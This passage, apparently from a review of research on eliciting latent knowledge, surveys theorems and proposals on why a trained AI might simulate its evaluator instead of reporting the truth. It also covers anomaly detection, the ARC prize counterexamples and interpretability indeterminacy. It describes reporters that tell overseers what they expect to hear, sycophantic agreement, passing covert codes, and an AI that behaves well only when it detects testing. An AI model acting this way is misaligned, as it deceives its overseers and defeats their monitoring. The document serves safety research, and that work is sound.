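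By Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough AI whose observations settle the question. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that the closer an AI comes to the best possible score under all changes, the closer its world-model must be to the truth. If the AI falls short of that score by at most δ, its probabilities are wrong by at most Cδ, for some constant C. The true answer has probability 1 given the observations, so the AI gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the true answer is therefore the AI's best guess.

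If developers could check every answer against the truth, they could train for honesty by rewarding true answers. But they have to rely on a human or automatic evaluator that may not know the truth. The evaluator makes a best guess, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. A mistake is *learnable* if the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator's answer then scores highest, so a robustly capable AI gives it.

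Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training method is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable in training if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a method may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest AI.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that judges whether pieces of code are correct, trained on a human engineer's verdicts. The numbers below are invented. The training set has 10,000 pieces of code, and the engineer judges all of them correctly. Later the AI judges 1,000 pieces written to mislead reviewers, and 250 of these contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Assume the AI can find them.

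| Code | Pieces | Engineer's verdict | Honest AI gets right | Simulator gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, correct | 7,000 | Correct | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Training, plain bug | 3,000 | Faulty | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Later, correct | 600 | Correct | 600 | 600 |
| Later, plain bug | 150 | Faulty | 150 | 150 |
| Later, subtle bug | 250 | Correct | 250 | 0 |

Both AIs get a perfect score in training. On the later code, the honest AI is right every time and the simulator is right 75% of the time. The simulator errs only on bugs that the engineer would also have missed.

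The proof compares two goals that the AI might have learned: saying what is true about the code, and saying what the engineer would say. On the training code, both goals reward exactly the same answers, so an AI that pursues either one gets the best possible training score. An indifferent method may therefore produce an AI that pursues the second goal. When that AI is given code with the subtle bugs, it answers "correct" because the engineer would. The argument is not specific to honesty, since Friedl and colleagues first prove it as a lemma about any two goals that agree throughout training and differ later, and then apply it to ELK.

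To turn this into a case of Theorem 5.1, suppose the engineer marks 20 of the training pieces correct even though they contain subtle bugs. The simulator still matches all 10,000 verdicts, but the honest AI matches only 9,980. If the 20 errors were random misclicks instead, neither AI could predict them, and both would match 9,980.

Economists already know how to make honesty the best strategy in some situations. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Scoring rules similarly reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. But these methods depend on the auctioneer handing over the item and on someone finding out whether the forecast event happened. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires more, because the AI has to keep answering honestly after training, when no reward follows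 and nobody may ever learn the truth.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.1 is relevant to nearly every large set of human answers, since nearly all contain some predictable mistakes, but it applies only to an AI that gets the best possible score. In the example, simulating the engineer improves the training score by only 0.2%, and a real network may well learn an honest policy that scores slightly lower. The theorem is therefore compatible with ARC's view that training could tolerate a few errors.

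Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on its assumption of indifference. If either AI could be the result, it follows almost immediately that the bad one could be. The theorem rules out a guarantee of an honest AI, but it doesn't establish how likely each result is. It would apply equally if the developers expected an honest AI 99% of the time or 1%.

The theorem shows that a solution must give developers grounds for expecting one AI over the other when both score equally well. A method that examines how the reporter computes its answers might do this, and so might a learning bias. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as covering training that depends only on an AI's behaviour, which is slightly too broad. The loss in ordinary gradient descent depends only on behaviour, but the procedure finds some networks far more easily than others with the same loss. If developers knew that it reliably found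 honest ones, their method would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

Like Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, the theorems assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables. This seems harmless for the impossibility result, because it makes the problem easier, and even an AI that thinks in exactly our concepts could learn to simulate its evaluator. The assumption matters more for Theorem 4.1, which guarantees that a capable AI's best guess about the diamond will be right, because the AI must then have a variable for the diamond. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the AI's answer affects nothing except its score, but the vault's owner would act on the answers.

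### The case for expecting honesty

An earlier post by Christiano, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, sets out the hopeful view. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that there is a simple way to translate the AI's world-model into language, and that gradient descent will find it because it gives good answers in training. If the AI then bought a stock because it expected the company to announce a merger, it would mention the merger when asked. Christiano's impression from seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers was that a large share of the optimists expected something like this to work. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical.

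Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, summarise some hopeful evidence. Networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. If a language model already has a clear concept of what is true, "say what is true" may be a simpler fit to the training answers than "say what is true, except where this person tends to slip up". The model could then become more accurate than its teachers, and experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels show some correction of this kind. But some human errors are also simple patterns. "Agree with the user" is very easy to learn, and it earns a lot of reward if the people who judge the answers like agreement.

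Harris and colleagues try to use what a model has already learned about its judges. During training, they tell it how reliable the judge of each answer is, and when they use it, they tell it that the judge is strict. In one of their experiments, a small language model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. Spotting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the judge was swayed, and a label in the prompt gave this value. Models trained without labels accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. Models trained with labels and then told that the judge was strict accepted 21.6% on average, though three of the nine training runs failed to improve.

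This gives the optimists only modest support, because training had already rewarded honesty under the stricter judges. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer earned more than agreement, so the model only had to continue the trend. The developers also knew exactly how the judge went wrong, but the vault's owner could not describe a trick that nobody has thought of. The owner would have to hope the reporter could work out what an infallible judge would say.

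The optimists' argument depends on which reporter is easier to build from what the predictor already contains. The direct translator can use the predictor's conclusions about the diamond, while the human simulator can use the predictor's model of people, if it has one. According to the post about the naive strategy, that model may give the simulator an advantage in any task that involves predicting people. A language model almost certainly represents the right answers to one-digit sums in an easily used form. But if the predictor represents the diamond's location as a complicated function of millions of numbers, translating it may be much harder than imitating a person watching a video. Success on sums is therefore weak evidence about the cases that worried ARC.

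Christiano and colleagues found that people who were generally optimistic about alignment seemed to hold one of two views. Some thought ELK would be easy even for extremely intelligent AI, perhaps because an AI that answered easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or because researchers would learn to read the answers from the network itself. Others thought it would be a real problem only for superintelligent AI, and that weaker systems, whose work people could still check piece by piece, would help solve it first.

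## Choosing the honest reporter by its inner workings

Two reporters that give the same answers can still compute them very differently, and training can take account of this. A *regulariser* is a penalty on some property of the reporter's construction, which developers add to its score:

total loss = error on the training answers + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the training answers contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same error, so minimising the total favours whichever has the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties, looking for one that would always be higher for the simulator. They found a counterexample to each, though they consider some counterexamples weak.

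### Description length

The most obvious penalty is on complexity, roughly the length of the shortest description of the reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole human world-model, including how concepts relate to each other, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video. The direct translator only needs instructions for finding each concept in the predictor's internal state. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond at a given place. The translator would then need instructions for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the human world-model to work out what a person would conclude.

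The breaker replies that the simulator's length depends only on the person, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. The correspondence c has to identify human concepts in the AI's terms, which may be very different from ours. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, c must describe which arrangements of objects are people. If it represents molecules, c must also describe which arrangements of molecules are objects. With atoms or fields, the description gets even longer, while the human world-model stays the same length.

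As an invented example, suppose a model of a person takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the translator takes 200,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's terms and ours. With three layers, the translator takes 600,000 bits and is the simpler reporter. With five layers, the two are equally simple, and with six or more, the simulator is simpler.

A standard way to formalise a preference for simplicity is to give a reporter of length L a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L). With k layers, the prior odds in Bayes' theorem, which the training answers cannot shift, are then

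P(T) / P(H) = 2^(1,000,000 − 200,000k)

At four layers this favours the translator by a factor of 2^200,000, and at six it favours the simulator by the same factor. Real training procedures don't follow this rule exactly, but a bias towards simplicity could make honesty nearly certain with one predictor and nearly impossible with another.

The same is true in the Game of Life example. The translator has to contain the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only has to contain rules for how the objects behave, such as that a D moves diagonally at speed 1, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator.

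Christiano gave another reason to expect a short simulator. People arrived at their world-model by looking, in effect, for simple models that predict well, so a search that prefers simple models can specify something like it with a short description. There is no comparable reason for c to be short. He also called the whole argument shaky. The layers can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but the inner workings of existing networks look complicated enough that translation could already be long.

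### Computation time

The simulator has to work out the best explanation of a video to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. This suggests penalising the time a reporter takes.

A very large predictor is again a problem. If it has 10¹³ variables and a typical question depends on many of them, even a small computation on each adds up. But this time the builder can reasonably reply that a larger predictor also does more inference, all of which the translator can reuse. If the simulator has to redo the hard parts from the video, the translator's advantage could grow with the predictor.

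The breaker therefore needs the inference in the training scenes to be fairly easy, so that the simulator can do it with a fixed amount of computation. As before, an encrypted message wouldn't separate the reporters, because probably neither could decrypt it. The builder needs questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out a clever set of such questions, and say that this counterexample leaves them much more hopeful than their earlier ones did. They would even accept a fastest reporter that used direct translation as only one of several tricks, because they hope to find a way to extract that part.

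### Reading the predictor's early work

A reporter looks suspicious if it reads only the predictor's final images and not the inferences that led to them, so the next penalty increases with all the computation that goes into the activations a reporter reads. It also increases with the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could minimize the penalty by reading the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

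Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because a person's answer depends on that.

In the counterexample, a very competent robber first hacks the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, it is clear that the owner will see nothing wrong, even though it is still open whether a theft will follow. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can establish that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the owner will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will say the diamond is safe.

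### Working with only one predictor

A translator depends on details of its predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalising reporters that work with many predictors. In their concrete version,

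penalty = length of the reporter + (length of the actual predictor − length of the simplest predictor the reporter works with)

The idea is that a translator's description also helps describe the predictor, because anyone who knows the human world-model and how it maps onto the predictor already knows a lot about the predictor. The predictor then needs less further description, which offsets some of the translator's length. The table applies this to the six-layer case, again with invented numbers.

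| Predictor and reporter | Reporter's length | Simplest predictor it works with | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000,000-bit predictor, translator | 1,200,000 | 9,500,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 10,000,000-bit predictor, simulator | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 50,000-bit predictor, translator | 1,200,000 | 50,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 50,000-bit predictor, simulator | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,040,000 |

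With the complicated predictor, the translator wins easily even though it is longer than the simulator. A simulator could appear specific by including a copy of the predictor and outputting nonsense whenever the real one fails a spot check, but the copy would add 10,000,000 bits.

The penalty fails when the predictor has a short description but is still far from human concepts, as a physics simulation would be, since it applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms. The description of such a predictor can't be shortened much, and a copy of the predictor adds almost no length. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the matter completely settled, because a good predictor also has to describe the starting state of the world, including people and their psychology, and that description can't be short. But they doubt that this rescues the penalty, because the human simulator describes people just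 as well as the translator does.

### Inconsistency across scenes

The simulator's answers about a single scene all look plausible to a person, but comparing its answers across many scenes may reveal a pattern that makes no sense.

Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. People can see this but don't realize that it corrupts nearby memory and makes tampering with the camera much easier. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and, independently, a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. People think tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance, so they expect the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time.

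Over many such scenes, the translator reports tampering in 49% and a successful defence in 1%, with both in about 0.5%, as one would expect of independent events. The diamond looks safe in half the scenes, and a person would consider the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of scenes. But it hardly ever reports both, when independence would give about 6%. Developers can penalise the simulator for giving answers in which tampering and a successful defence seem to rule each other out for no reason.

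A more elaborate simulator could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. It would have to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might find these errors, without running the huge predictor on many scenes. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, running this smaller model many times would still take much less computation than translating.

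Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage. The reporter has no information about which other scenes people will compare with the current one, so answering truthfully could be the easiest way to stay consistent.

### The continuity condition

Christiano had earlier considered a condition on c itself. Let t be a change that people can describe, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left". Let f′ carry out this change on a state of the AI's world-model, and f on a state of the human one. A good translation should satisfy

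c(f′(t, s′)) ≈ f(t, c(s′))

so that turning the camera and then translating gives about the same result as translating and then turning the camera.

The human simulator's map, c*, violates this. Let s′ be a state in which the diamond is gone and a picture in front of the camera perfectly hides its absence. c* translates s′ as "the diamond is there". If we translate first and then turn the camera in the human model, the diamond is still there, seen from a slightly different angle. If we first turn the camera in the AI's model, the edge of the picture comes into view, and c* translates the new state as "somebody has put up a picture". The direct translator gives "the diamond is gone" in either order.

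To impose the condition, developers would have to know f′, the change to the AI's internal state that corresponds to turning the camera. They could search for a change that makes the forecast video look right, but this would define f′ through the video, which is how c* works. They could instead assume that a small change in the activations corresponds to a small change in the world, but Christiano thought this assumption was very brittle.

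### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far. Most entries explored ideas ARC had also considered.

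One of the prizes went to Sam Marks for a version of the continuity idea. In his example, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera in a series of attempts, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores facts as sentences in some internal language. Inserting a "not" barely changes this predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the honest translator's answer also changes abruptly.

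Another group of entries rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because the simulator's answers depend only on the video. But a reporter can vary its answers without conveying anything. Suppose the video doesn't reveal whether a guard outside the frame is awake, and a person would call it 50/50. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, by scrambling the activations into an arbitrary number and answering "awake" if the number is even. Its answers vary as the reward requires and never contradict the video, but they carry no information about the guard. Proposals of this kind got at most an honourable mention.

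Several winners tried to fix this by requiring the answers to be useful to another AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would be hard to use, but a reporter could still pass information in a code, through its choice of words or through arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no view. Restricting the wording and checking for consistency blocks the simple codes. To defeat the better proposals, ARC had to assume that enough loosely constrained facts, such as events on the far side of the Moon, remain for an efficient code. ARC awarded prizes to these proposals because it considered this a substantive extra assumption.

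Some proposals compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, to discard whatever would help in guessing what a person will believe. ARC replied that the most compact summary might consist of the human simulator's conclusions, which would defeat the purpose. ARC was unsure of this reply too, because it is not clear that any network could compute such a summary in a reasonable time.

Other families of proposals met these counterexamples:

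- Developers could check whether a reporter is easy to convert into a model that predicts people. A simulator with deliberately scrambled code would pass.
- They could limit how many activations the reporter reads. Sometimes fewer activations are enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true.
- They could edit the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer to one question, rerun the predictor, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could watch one fixed spot in the state for signs of editing, treat any edit there as a description of the imagined situation, and answer as a person would about that.

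One proposal is to train a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. It is close to a view, which ARC finds common among machine learning researchers, that a system that starts out honest will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. The proposal looks good under the invented numbers from earlier, where moving an honest reporter from five layers to six takes 200,000 bits and replacing it with a simulator takes 1,000,000. The breaker replies that the predictor may develop a new way of predicting and average its forecasts with the old ones. If there is nothing in between the two ways, the reporter needs a second translator built from scratch, at perhaps 1,200,000 bits, and adding a simulator for the new part takes fewer.

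The prize entries also included strategies based on better training data and one that has the predictor hand part of its work to a model that reasons in human concepts.

ARC recommended that anyone who had to act immediately train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if even one reports tampering. A bad reporter will probably resemble the human simulator, so it will tend to miss tampering rather than invent it. The approach seems sensible as long as nothing in training rewards false alarms, but at least one reporter still has to be right. Requiring the reporters to agree would be much worse, since a majority of simulators would outvote an honest translator.

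### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together, though this was also their vaguest approach. Suppose one neuron in the predictor represents that the diamond is in the room at ten minutes, another represents that it is there at eleven, and a strong connection joins them. The translator's answers about the two times agree because the predictor links these facts, whereas the simulator's agree because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. Training could favour the translator if developers had a precise account of such reasons, but Christiano and colleagues admitted that they did not have one.

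ARC next looked for explanations of the predictor's own behaviour. In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, developers first explain why the predictor gives the outputs it does in ordinary cases, then flag any output that arises in some other way. In the vault, a diamond on the pedestal in one frame is nearly always there in the next, and the explanation is that diamonds stay where they are unless somebody moves them. If a new plan leads to the same images because of a hacked camera, this explanation no longer accounts for the forecast, and the detector flags it. In an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Filan (2023) introduced the idea as a way of noticing strange events inside a network that might warn of a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has behaved well turns on its developers.

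This avoids the choice between two reporters because nobody needs to find c, but it also gives the owner less information. If an alarm went off, the owner would know only that the diamond looks safe for an unusual reason, and some unusual reasons are harmless.

It also requires a formal notion of explanation, and ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate one. ARC's candidate was *heuristic* reasoning, which starts from a simple estimate and revises it when someone points out a relevant fact. For example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent coin flips, and consider the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃). Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct probability is 1/8, and one can explain the difference without running the circuit by pointing out that both brackets use x₂.

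Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested cruder detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, training them to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. On some tasks the detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough where little is at stake.

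### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports that the center has moved to a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average behavior more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Random tests are of little use for rare disasters. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but someone who understood this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply them.

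ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that this kind of estimate never has to do worse than sampling. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an average whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the conjecture, for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. (The full statement averages over a range of questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.)

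The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, and the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0. If the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should estimate an average of 0.0001, while sampling would give 1. This counterintuitive rule makes sense for an AI that behaves well in every test because it can tell it is being tested.

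The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects these explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would read them. ARC's *AlgZoo* now treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. The programme has therefore moved far from answers in human language, although ARC still presents it on its home page as the most promising approach to the agenda in the ELK report.

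A footnote to *Competing with sampling* describes the original plan for the vault. Let C be a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe, and let A output 1 when C reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Developers would train the AI to minimise the average of max{C, A}, so that it gets a good score only when C reports no catastrophe for the usual reason. C would have to be good enough that the AI could fool it only by trying to.

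By 2026 anomaly detection had become an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme, even though it is the part that bears most directly on the stolen diamond. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a member of ARC who does not speak for the whole organisation, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and the writer cannot say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. The writer values it because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good through hacked cameras.

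ARC's main plan is now to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. If the network learned a fact about transistors that no person knows, the record would include it. ARC thinks it has to watch the training because extracting all the structure from a finished network may be infeasible, as it would be if somebody had encrypted the network's workings.

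The results so far concern much simpler systems. In 2025 ARC had a method that was competitive with sampling for networks with random weights, and partial progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer. An outside review, *ARC's research agenda*, counts the work on random networks as the one concrete result. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty for any explanation of limited length. The explanation must reliably cover a hidden plan to deceive, which makes no difference to the network's performance in training, without also covering everything else that makes no difference. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC's answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps no more comforting.

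Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

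## Whether there is one correct translation

Christiano and colleagues designed their penalties to make training prefer the direct translator, so they assumed that there is a correct correspondence c to find. If several correspondences count as correct but give different answers about the diamond, even a perfect training method would have no definite target. Philosophers have drawn similar conclusions about human languages since at least 1960, and researchers proved a related result about neural networks in 2025.

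### Quine's linguist

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits equally well, because every rabbit has undetached parts. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speakers' expression for "the same as", which could mean "part of the same rabbit as" if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist's difficulty with that of engineers who try to work out what a machine's symbols refer to.

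Three premises lead from this story to the *indeterminacy of translation*:

1. The evidence for a translation is what speakers do, including which sentences they accept in which circumstances.
2. Incompatible translations can fit all this evidence, because a change to one word can make up for a change to another.
3. No further fact about meaning decides between them.

If all three hold, there is no fact about which translation is right. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates this as a failure of *identifiability*, meaning the same observations fit several choices of what to estimate and how to represent it.

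The first premise looks weak for neural networks, because engineers can read and alter every activation. Quine would probably not have accepted this, since he held that even all the physical facts do not determine a single translation. But his example would not worry the owner of the vault, because a reporter that translates some internal state as "undetached diamond parts are on the pedestal" gives the same warning about a theft as one that translates it as "a diamond is on the pedestal". The owner has a problem only if two equally good translations give different answers to a plain question.

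### Putnam's argument and a network with four states

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument produces translations that do disagree. In logic, an *interpretation* assigns an object to each name and a collection of objects to each general term. Putnam's first premise is that our words can get their meaning only through the sentences we hold true and the observations we make. His second is that any consistent set of sentences is true under many interpretations, since one can shuffle the objects and reassign the words to match. His third is that we can't exclude the unwanted interpretations by adding that "diamond" refers to whatever causes people to use the word, because this only adds another sentence, whose words, including "causes", can be reinterpreted in the same way.

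An essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, applies this argument to ELK. It treats the teacher's answers as the sentences, the predictor's internal states as the objects, and the reporter as a dictionary between them. Gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and many dictionaries may do so. Speakers of both languages can point out mistakes in an ordinary translation, but the reporter gets no such correction from the predictor.

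A hypothetical predictor with only four internal states shows how this could happen. People can see the video, and a separate alarm sounds when somebody has tampered with the camera. They then report the tampering but give no answer about the diamond.

| Internal state | Video shows | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Diamond | Present, camera working | Present, camera working |
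| 2 | Diamond | Present, camera faked | Gone, camera faked |
| 3 | Diamond | Gone, camera faked | Present, camera faked |
| 4 | Empty pedestal | Gone, camera working | Gone, camera working |

Both dictionaries make all the teacher's answers true. If the first is right, a reporter that uses the second will report a theft in state 2, where there was none, and miss the one in state 3. This reporter is not a human simulator, because its answer depends on the predictor's state even when the video stays the same.

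Now suppose the predictor also forecasts what the camera will show after a guard repairs it. In its computation, a repair changes state 2 to state 1 and state 3 to state 4. This fits the first dictionary, in which the repaired camera shows what was there all along. Under the second dictionary, repairing the camera would make a missing diamond appear and a present one vanish.

A defender of the second dictionary could answer that "repair" stands for a different operation, one that takes state 2 to state 4 and state 3 to state 1. The predictor never performs this operation, but logic does not require a word to stand for something the predictor does. This answer relies on Putnam's third premise. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. He favoured the constraint that words refer,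 as far as possible, to natural groupings of things. This suggests that a dictionary for the network should respect the operations the network performs and be as simple as possible.

If neither the repair nor anything else made states 2 and 3 lead to different forecasts, nothing in the network would favour either dictionary. But then it would also be doubtful that the predictor knew where the diamond was, as it would be with a perfect and permanent fake.

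According to the Alignment Forum essay, many scrambled dictionaries will probably fail as the teacher gives more answers, because few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. The essay's greater concern is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. Logicians have had general methods for constructing such interpretations since Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. The reporter could even use a new dictionary for each question.

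The essay concludes that true answers fail to select the intended dictionary, though that dictionary may still exist. It proposes training the reporter on the work of experts who examine the network piece by piece, and following each of the network's terms from when it emerges in training. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on ever since. Seeing where a network's terms came from may likewise make them easier to interpret.

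### When any network implements any algorithm

Researchers who study the insides of networks have a stricter test than checking whether answers are true. In *causal abstraction*, they write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and look for a map φ between those variables and the network's activations. For example, the task might be to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results.

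To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs, the base and the source. They use φ to translate both sets of activations, copy the part that stands for "the left pair matches" from the source into the base, and translate back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with one part taken from φ(h_source))

Then they let the network finish running. The map's score is the share of swaps that have the same effect on the network's output as they would have on the algorithm's.

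Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test excludes almost nothing if φ can be any invertible map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
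4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has a map φ that passes every swap, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. The proof works because φ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so φ can compute any variable the algorithm uses, whether or not the network computes it. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new values to activations that produce the required output. The second and third assumptions can fail in some networks, though Sutter and colleagues give reasons to think they usually hold.

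The four-state predictor shows the same weakness. Under the second dictionary, "keep the diamond as it is and restore the camera" means moving the network from state 3 to state 1. When the engineer does this, the video shows a diamond, as the dictionary implies. The wrong dictionary passes the test because the engineer also used it to decide which change to make.

Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps could align an algorithm even with networks that couldn't do the task. They had language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Of the sizes they tested, only models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this. But when they used a neural network as the map, they could align the algorithm perfectly with models of every size whose parameters were still random. When they allowed only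 linear maps, the alignment score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training.

The flexible maps did worse when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is a useful check because a map that captures something in the network should also work on them. But the theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. It means that passing all the swaps is not a reason to prefer one description of the network over another, but it doesn't imply that every algorithm describes the network equally well.

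Putnam and John Searle had similarly argued, in 1988 and 1992, that almost any physical system would count as running any program if the mapping had to meet only minimal requirements. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers that anyone who says a network implements an algorithm must also say which maps are allowed. For the task with two pairs of objects, researchers found the variables in a trained network using only a rotation of its activations, which is a very simple map.

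### Limits on the map

The obvious way to get a single correct translation is therefore to require a simple map, such as a linear one. An arbitrary map can contain the whole algorithm, whereas a linear map can only take fixed weighted sums of the activations.

Even this restriction is too weak. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable, and swapping this variable between "the man" and "the woman" changes the verb from "is" to "are". A researcher who saw only the swaps would wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb. In experiments on a real model with no added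 neuron, training also found such a map.

The second case in the paper is easier to mistake for a discovery. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, might plausibly have an internal variable for carrying the one. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment of two coordinates succeeded. Then the researchers deleted those two coordinates, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The variable could control the answer, but the model hardly needed it. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

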